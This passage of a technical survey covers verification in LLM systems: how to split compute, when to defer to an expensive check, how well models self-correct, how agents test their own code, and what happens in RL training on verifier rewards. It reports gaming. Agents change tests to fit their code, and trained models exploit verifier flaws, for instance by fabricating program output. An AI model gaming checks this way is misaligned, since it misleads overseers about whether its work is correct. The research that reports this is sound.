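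For systems that verify solutions, Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of verdicts per solution as C^0.39, where C is the available computation. With ten times the computation, a system should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each.

Exponents fitted to one model and dataset may not suit another. Iyengar adapted them into a general rule, which came within 0.05 points of the best choice on MATH-500 but fell 1.2 points short of it on GPQA. On MATH with a simulated verifier, the rule fell about 12 points short, mostly because it always used the strongest solver, and small budgets didn't cover even one of that solver's answers.

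A majority vote needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. Two proofs or two patches are rarely identical, so for these tasks the usual alternative to a verifier is a better single attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) argues that verification should also be compared with giving the solver a larger reasoning budget from the start, because a second try after a check can make a correct answer wrong as well as fix a wrong one.

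### Deferring to a stronger check

Many systems have both a cheap check, such as an LLM's score, and an expensive one, such as a human expert's review. They can save money by using the expensive check only when the cheap one is inconclusive. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani et al., ICML 2026) proves that if the cheap score is calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of answers with a score of 0.7 are correct, the best policy based on that score has two thresholds. The system accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to the expensive check.

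The thresholds follow from the costs. Suppose an expert review costs $1, showing a wrong answer costs $10 and discarding a correct one costs $4. If an answer is correct with probability w, accepting it costs $10 × (1 − w) on average, rejecting it costs $4 × w and reviewing it costs $1. Accepting is cheapest above w = 0.9, rejecting is cheapest below w = 0.25 and reviewing is cheapest in between. If a review cost more than $2.86, it would never be worthwhile, and the cheapest policy would be to accept answers above w = 0.71 and reject those below it.

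A calibrated first check reduces the expert's work only when it gives some answers scores near 0 or 1, a property that Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. If the solver is right 60% of the time, a verifier that scores every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but in this example it would send every answer to the expert.

Since real scores may not be calibrated, the paper also gives an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds during use. The operator sets one target for the share of wrong answers accepted without review, such as 10%, and another for the share of correct answers rejected without review. Each time a review finds a wrong answer, the algorithm raises the upper threshold if the answer scored above it and lowers the threshold slightly if not. The increases and decreases balance when 10% of wrong answers score above the threshold.

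For this to work, the system must also send a random sample of its confident verdicts to the expensive check. Otherwise it can't detect wrong answers it has confidently accepted. If it audits 5% of its confident verdicts, it counts each audited one 20 times so that the sample represents all of them.

On small Sudoku puzzles, where the model proposed one digit at a time, the method came close to full checking with far fewer expensive checks:

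| Policy | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both error targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both error targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both error targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

On the hardest MATH problems, the low-compute scores were less decisive and the savings were smaller. The method solved 60% of these problems using 2 compute-heavy checks per problem, while checking everything solved 63.5% using 2.8 checks per problem.

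The algorithm's guarantee makes no assumptions about the questions, but it is weak until a lot of data has accumulated. With 1,000 wrong answers and a 5% audit rate, one term of the bound alone allows an error rate 42 percentage points above the target, at 95% confidence. In the experiments, the error rates settled near their targets, but these rates are averages over all questions, so the system could meet a 10% target overall while accepting 30% of the wrong answers on one topic.

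The same idea applies when the system has many candidates for one question. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) studies systems that rank candidates with a low-compute score and send only the best few to a high-compute verifier. Any fixed number of candidates and verifications uses too much compute on easy questions or searches too little on hard ones, so the method adjusts both numbers for each question. If candidates must meet several criteria, the system also has to divide the budget among the criteria. In *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the scores so far to choose which candidate and criterion to check next.

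### Stopping when the solver reacts to the verdicts

The calculations so far assume that the solver doesn't learn from rejections. A solver that retries after seeing the verifier's feedback may produce an answer that exploits the verifier's weaknesses, and an FPR measured on fresh answers will then be too low. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, October 2026) gives a stopping rule for this case. The rule needs records of complete past runs by the same solver and verifier, with a correct label for every proposal.

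At each round, the rule compares the new proposal with the wrong proposals that past runs made at the same round. A model trained on the labelled runs gives each proposal a weight, which is higher the more its recent verifier scores look like those of a correct proposal. The evidence for the new proposal is

evidence = M × (its weight / total weight of all M proposals)

where M counts the new proposal and the past wrong ones. If the new proposal is wrong too, it is just one more member of the group, so its evidence averages 1. A quantity that can't be negative and averages 1 reaches 100 at most 1% of the time. A system that runs for ten rounds and accepts only at 100 or more therefore has at most a 10% chance of making a false acceptance.

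That threshold is hard to reach. With 99 past wrong proposals, the evidence can't exceed 100 even if all 99 have a weight of zero. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to find how far they can relax the thresholds while keeping the error within the target.

They tested the rule in a simulation where the verifier gradually shifts its reward from the right target to a neighboring wrong one. With an error target of 10%, the average error was 8.2%. They also applied the rule to protein design, using a fast structure predictor as the verifier and AlphaFold 3 to label 300 runs for each of two generators. They didn't test it with LLM judges.

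The target limits the error rate across all runs, not just those that accept an answer, and a run that accepts nothing counts as having no errors. If only half of the runs accept an answer, a 10% target allows 20% of the accepted answers to be wrong. The guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the recorded ones, so a new solver or verifier requires new records.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

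The best way to split a budget between generating answers and verifying them depends on the task, the models, their prices and the size of the budget. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, chooses the split using labelled pilot data. In tests on mathematics, science questions, code and software agents, the best version of SPLIT for each setting came within 0.02 to 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

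The method can choose a good plan without accurate forecasts, because an error that affects every option equally doesn't change their order. On MATH with a simulated verifier, its largest forecasting error averaged 11 points, but the plan it chose was only 0.5 points below the best. On SWE-Bench Verified, a simple curve fitted to the pilot predicted the results of submitting the highest-scoring patch better than the method did.

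The pilot is small compared with a full deployment, but it may still need many labels. Half of MATH-500 with 32 answers per problem comes to 8,000 answers. A program can label that many, but experts grading legal analyses could label far fewer. A smaller pilot should be enough to choose between a few very different plans, but not between plans whose results differ by only a point.

The steps are:

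1. Collect and label a sample as for measuring gain, with several answers per question from each solver under consideration, and set half of the questions aside. The solvers must be the ones the system will use. When Iyengar forecast the coverage of newer software agents from a small pilot of the oldest ones, every method predicted far too little.
2. Run the verifier on every answer. If the plan might include repeated verdicts or several judges, collect at least two verdicts per answer to see how often they make the same mistake.
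3. List the plans that fit the budget. With one solver, the number of answers is the budget divided by the cost of an answer plus its verdicts, rounded down. Include a plan with no verifier, a majority vote over answers if a program can compare them, and one longer attempt. Use actual prices, because they can change the ranking. On CodeContests, always using the strongest model was the best plan if every model cost the same per token, and lost 0.9 points when the price was proportional to model size.
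4. Estimate each plan's success question by question, not from pooled error rates, with the formula or a replay of the saved answers. Count blanks and wrong answers at what they would really cost.
5. Before paying for a second solver, check whether it solves the questions on which the first one fails. For Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on MATH, independent failures would have made mixing the two worth 5 points, but the actual gain was 1.6.
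6. Test the winning plan on the questions set aside, next to the cheapest plan that came close. If the difference is within the margin of error, use the cheaper one.

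## Acting on a verdict: repairing answers and training on them

Sampling again after a rejection discards the rejected answer. A system can instead ask the solver to repair that answer, or use the verdicts to train the solver.

Finding an error and fixing it are separate abilities, and a model can fail at either. Suppose again that a solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and that the verifier rejects 24 of the 40 wrong answers and 6 of the 60 right ones. If the solver then fixes half of the rejected wrong answers and spoils half of the rejected right ones, it gains 12 and loses 3, and accuracy rises to 69%. At the same rates, a solver that starts with 90 right answers gains 3 and loses 4.5, and accuracy falls to 88.5%.

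*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls the share of wrong answers that end up right the recovery rate, and the share of right answers that end up wrong the harm rate. With a starting accuracy of p,

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × recovery rate − p × harm rate

At 90% accuracy, the recovery rate has to be more than nine times the harm rate before revision helps at all.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

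Early reports that models could correct their own reasoning often relied on an answer key. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. When the key stopped the process as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CSQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, accuracy fell for every model after one round:

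| Model | GSM8K | CSQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 75.1% | 75.8% → 38.1% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 91.5% | 82.0% → 79.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% → 88.0% | 84.0% → 81.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% → 43.5% | 64.0% → 37.5% |

A system needs little skill at correction to achieve the gain seen with the answer key. CSQA questions have five options, so a system that guessed a new option after each wrong answer would fix half of its errors within the two rounds allowed. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy to about 88%.

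Other reported gains came from a poor first prompt. On a constrained writing task, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1% with the prompts from earlier work. When Huang and colleagues wrote a more informative first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction, which lowered the score to 75.1%. A fair test of a revision step therefore starts with its instructions already in the original prompt.

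These models are old, and newer ones do better on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, again without outside feedback. The table gives the share of all questions on which revision fixed a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. SAT is the same kind of logic puzzle as 3SAT. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions, and the study used only the multiple-choice ones.

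| Model | SAT, fixed | SAT, spoiled | HLE, fixed | HLE, spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5% | 0.4% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6% | 0.4% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0% | 0% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On SAT, a model can check its answer directly, so it rarely replaces a correct one. On HLE, some of the revisions look like new guesses. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% right at first. If it had ignored its first answers and tried again with the same chance of success, it would have changed 9.8% of all its answers from wrong to right and another 9.8% from right to wrong. The actual results were close to this.

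A second attempt can also fix an error that the model never noticed. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10% of its errors on school mathematics problems but corrected 29% when asked to check and revise. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% and corrected 27%. The study is small and both models are old, but it shows why a repair rate is a poor measure of how well a model detects errors. Li tested repairs only on wrong answers, so the results don't measure how many right answers the same prompt would have made wrong.

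### Ten agents that check their own work

An agent that can run commands can check its answer by compiling a program, running tests or inspecting a file, rather than only rereading what it wrote. But benchmarks normally score only the final result, which doesn't show whether the agent correctly judged the solution it checked.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, found a way to measure this. Ten models attempted the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times each, and the researchers analyzed each run as follows:

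1. Three LLM judges read the record of the run and mark the command after which the agent first has a complete solution. The solution may be wrong, but the agent could have submitted it.
2. The judges note whether the agent then checks this solution and whether the checks expose an error. They don't see the official score.
3. A program repeats the agent's commands in a fresh environment, up to the marked one, and runs the official tests on the result.
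4. The researchers compare the agent's own finding with the official result, and with the official result for the final solution.

In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof in a formal language. Its first complete version failed the official tests. The agent ran the compiler, which reported an error in one step. The agent rewrote that step and recompiled the proof. The final version passed, so this run counts as a wrong first solution, a detected error and a successful repair.

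These are the averages over the ten models:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% |
| Wrong solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.43% |
| Error reports that concerned a wrong solution | 92.65% |
| Correct solutions that passed the checks | 90.25% |
| Passed solutions that were correct | 51.52% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% |

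The agents checked their work almost every time, although the software running them didn't prompt them to. They passed about 90% of correct solutions (TPR) and about 39% of incorrect ones (FPR), which is respectable for self-verification. Only half of the passed solutions were correct, because only 31.9% of first solutions were. A solution that passed was about 20 percentage points more likely to be correct than first solutions overall.

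The measurements aren't exact. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three judges' labels were correct between 77% and 87% of the time. The replay was more reliable, giving a valid result in 98% of cases.

### Why accuracy still rose by 25 points

Average accuracy rose from 31.9% for first solutions to 57.3% for final ones, a gain of 25.4 points. The agents missed four errors in ten and repaired only half of those they caught, but two thirds of the first solutions were wrong, so even a mediocre repair process could fix many of them. The checks also rarely flagged correct solutions as wrong.

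For each model, the gain from repairing detected errors is the share of first solutions that were wrong, times the share of those errors detected, times the share of detected errors repaired. This averages 18 or 19 points. The remaining gain of about 7 points must come from wrong solutions in which the first checks found nothing. The agents may have discovered those errors later, or the judges may have marked a solution as complete while the agent was still working on it. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this remainder is about 17 of its 36.5 points, so many of the errors it "missed" were absent from its final solutions.

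The results for individual models, rounded to whole percentages, show two different weaknesses:

| Model | First solution correct | Final solution correct | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Passed solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 27% | 70% | 24% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 46% | 66% | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 38% | 72% | 25% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25% | 48% | 63% | 36% | 45% |
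| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 57% | 63% | 55% | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 45% | 71% | 31% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 77% | 49% | 68% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 79% | 54% | 76% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 78% | 58% | 71% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 79% | 50% | 75% | 64% |

The four strongest agents detected a smaller share of their errors than any Qwen model did, but they repaired far more of the errors they found. The lower detection rates fit the earlier finding that strong solvers' errors are harder to catch. Luo and colleagues stress that repair success correlated with final accuracy at 0.98. Part of that correlation is to be expected, because a repaired solution counts toward final accuracy and a better solver is likely to be better at repairs.

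For a strong agent, then, detecting a failure may be a bigger obstacle than repairing it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested this with programs that agents had written, some of which included checks meant to raise an alarm if the program stopped working. After each failure, the researchers called the agent back without telling it what had changed. OpenAI's Codex repaired 161 of the 169 failures that had raised no alarm. Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B often failed to make the repair, so better alarms would have helped them less. These figures cover only failures, so they don't show how often an unnecessary call would break a working program.

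Passing tests can be especially weak evidence when an agent builds on its own earlier work. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages. Their code passed their own tests at the end of 73.8% of stages. It also passed hidden tests in only 52.7% of those stages, compared with 50.4% of all stages. This implies that the agents' tests passed about 77% of correct code (TPR) and about 70% of incorrect code (FPR). After a failed stage, agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed one in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

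An agent can notice a problem and still misjudge its cause. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes coding agents that keep applying plausible repairs to the wrong part of a program long after the run can no longer succeed. It recommends testing the suspected cause before attempting a repair and limiting how long an agent may keep trying.

### When the check contains the same mistake

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined why agents submit wrong code that has passed their own tests. Their 17 tasks use the finite element method, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Six models worked in two agent systems, and 249 runs ended with a submission that failed the independent evaluation. LLM judges then looked for weaknesses in the agents' checks, and could list several for one run:

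| Weakness | Share of the 249 failed runs |
|---|---|
| The tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% |
| The agent relied on general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
| The tests shared an error or unvalidated assumption with the code | 28.5% |
| The agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the code after its last test | 6.0% |
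| The tests tolerated errors that were too large | 4.4% |

Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation to calculate its tests' expected results. The code passed those tests but failed four of the five official checks. More tests based on that interpretation wouldn't have helped. In another run, GPT-5.6 Sol tested its code only on a cube, and the code failed on a distorted shape. Testing a second shape might have exposed that error without outside help.

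The 28.5% is a share of failed runs, and successful runs may contain the same weaknesses, which did no harm there. The labels are also uncertain, because the three judges fully agreed on only 104 runs and another model decided the remaining 145.

Hamdi and colleagues then tried splitting the work between a coder, which writes the program, and a tester, which writes tests from the task description without seeing the source code or the coder's conversation. The tester keeps its tests from one version to the next, sends written feedback and decides when to submit. On one task, Claude Fable 5.1's first program matched a known solution almost exactly but failed some of GPT-6 Astra's tests with other loads and shapes. The feedback led to two corrections, and the third version passed all 27 of the tester's tests and the official evaluation.

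With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, compared with 70 when Astra wrote the code alone in a single response. With the roles reversed, 75 were correct, compared with 74 for Fable alone. The models couldn't run code in the single-response condition, so even Astra's improvement may come from execution and revision rather than from a separate tester. A fair test would give one agent the same tools and budget. The tester also approved all 16 wrong submissions across both pairings, so using a separate tester reduces the risk of shared mistakes but doesn't remove it.

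### Training an agent to check and repair

Luo and colleagues also tried to train smaller models to check solutions better. The usual way to train an agent is to have a stronger model, the teacher, complete tasks and then train the smaller model, the student, to imitate the whole record. The student is therefore trained on checks of the teacher's solutions, which contain different mistakes from the student's own.

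Their method, Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation (SCVD), instead starts from a complete solution by the student. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment, with an instruction to check the solution, repair any error and check again. The researchers keep only the runs that end in a correct solution and delete the instruction from them. They then train the student to imitate the teacher's part of each run, with the student's part as context.

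They compared this with imitation of complete teacher runs, using the same tasks and the same number of examples:

| Student | Test | Before training | Complete teacher runs | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-Bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
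| Qwen3.5-27B | SWE-Bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | SWE-Bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

SCVD raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 10 to 17 points. Imitating complete runs lowered performance on SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks differ in kind from the training tasks, and SCVD avoided most of that loss.

Better checking explains at most part of the improvement. Of the average gain of 12.7 points, 5.5 came from better first solutions, even though the training covered only the steps after the first solution. The other 7.2 came from changes made in those later steps, which could reflect better detection of errors, better repairs or both.

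The researchers tested whether the student's own mistakes matter by training Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of runs that differed only in which model wrote the first solution. Accuracy was 33.3% when the student wrote it, 29.2% when the teacher did, and in between when either of two other Qwen models did. The difference is plausible but uncertain because each figure averages only three evaluation runs, which often differed by several points.

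### What happens when verdicts become rewards

SCVD uses correct results to select examples for imitation, whereas reinforcement learning rewards the model for every answer a verifier accepts. In reinforcement learning, the verifier usually has an answer key or a set of tests, but it still makes errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of these errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their frequency.

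Random errors are the simplest case. Suppose every accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and every rejected one earns 0. Correct answers then earn the TPR on average, and wrong answers earn the FPR. Because GRPO compares each reward with its group's average, only the difference between the two matters:

strength of the signal = TPR − FPR

A perfect verifier gives a strength of 1, while one with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% gives 0.6. Dividing by the spread of the rewards, as GRPO does, changes the size of the steps but not their direction.

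Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over time. If p is the model's chance of solving a problem and s is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in their simplified model

speed at which p rises = learning rate × (TPR − FPR) / s × p² × (1 − p)²

Accuracy rises if the TPR exceeds the FPR, stays the same if they are equal and falls if the FPR is larger. A filter has a positive verifier gain under the same condition that makes accuracy rise. The formula also shows that a model can't learn from a problem it never solves, because p is then zero and there is no correct answer to reinforce. In experiments on writing Python programs with Qwen2.5-3B, Rad and colleagues corrupted the verdicts at random and found that accuracy switched between rising and falling as predicted.

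In theory, random errors only slow learning down as long as the TPR is larger than the FPR. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B came close to this, reaching 72.0% on MATH-500 with the verdicts on 40% of its training questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct verdicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. Training runs also have a limited budget, so slower learning can mean lower final accuracy. Across models and settings in another study, random errors lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

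### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Verifier errors that depend on what the answer looks like are more dangerous, because training can make the model produce more of the answers that trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with decimal sums, where a program can compute the right answer. They altered the verifier so that it also accepted any response containing a chosen word, even if the sum was wrong.

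With a correct verifier, accuracy reached 85.6%. When the verifier rewarded responses containing a polite opening word, the model learned to start with that word and mostly kept calculating properly, but accuracy stalled at 64.3%. Once nearly every response contains the word and earns the same reward, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

When the model associated the word with programming, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model learned the rewarded habit of writing something that looked like a program and its output, but it invented the result instead of calculating it. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how common the habit was at the start and whether it tended to accompany right or wrong answers.

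The FPR at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to the risk. In another test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Accepting only answers on one side halved the range and lowered the initial FPR but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Rejecting correct answers was less harmful, even when the rejections followed a pattern. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. A verifier that rejects all answers in one subject does more harm, because the model can't avoid the rejections and learns nothing in that subject.

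Using a correct verifier at every tenth step mostly prevented the stall but only slowed the collapse. Using it at every second step prevented the collapse, but even then the model usually kept the habit alongside its correct calculations.

These are artificial errors on simple sums, but Gupta and Joshi found similar failures with real verifiers. In one study, training against an LLM judge collapsed in five of ten mathematics runs, mostly because the model stopped giving real answers. Retraining the judge on the false acceptances found this way prevented the collapses, though a new search still found other false acceptances. Not every false acceptance is exploitable. In another study, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8 points without affecting accuracy on new problems.

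The risk is also high when the model provides its own reward. Some methods reward the answer that most of a model's samples agree on, which can help on small sets of problems. But in longer training, the model becomes more confident in its existing answers, including the wrong ones. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another study, labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers chose those problems carefully.

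A rising reward therefore doesn't prove that a model is improving. A team that trains on verdicts should regularly test the model on questions with trusted answers that aren't used to compute the reward, and stop if accuracy falls while the reward rises. It should also measure the verifier's TPR and FPR on the model's latest answers, because training changes the answers that the verifier sees. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both at least at the start and end of training, and testing more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.
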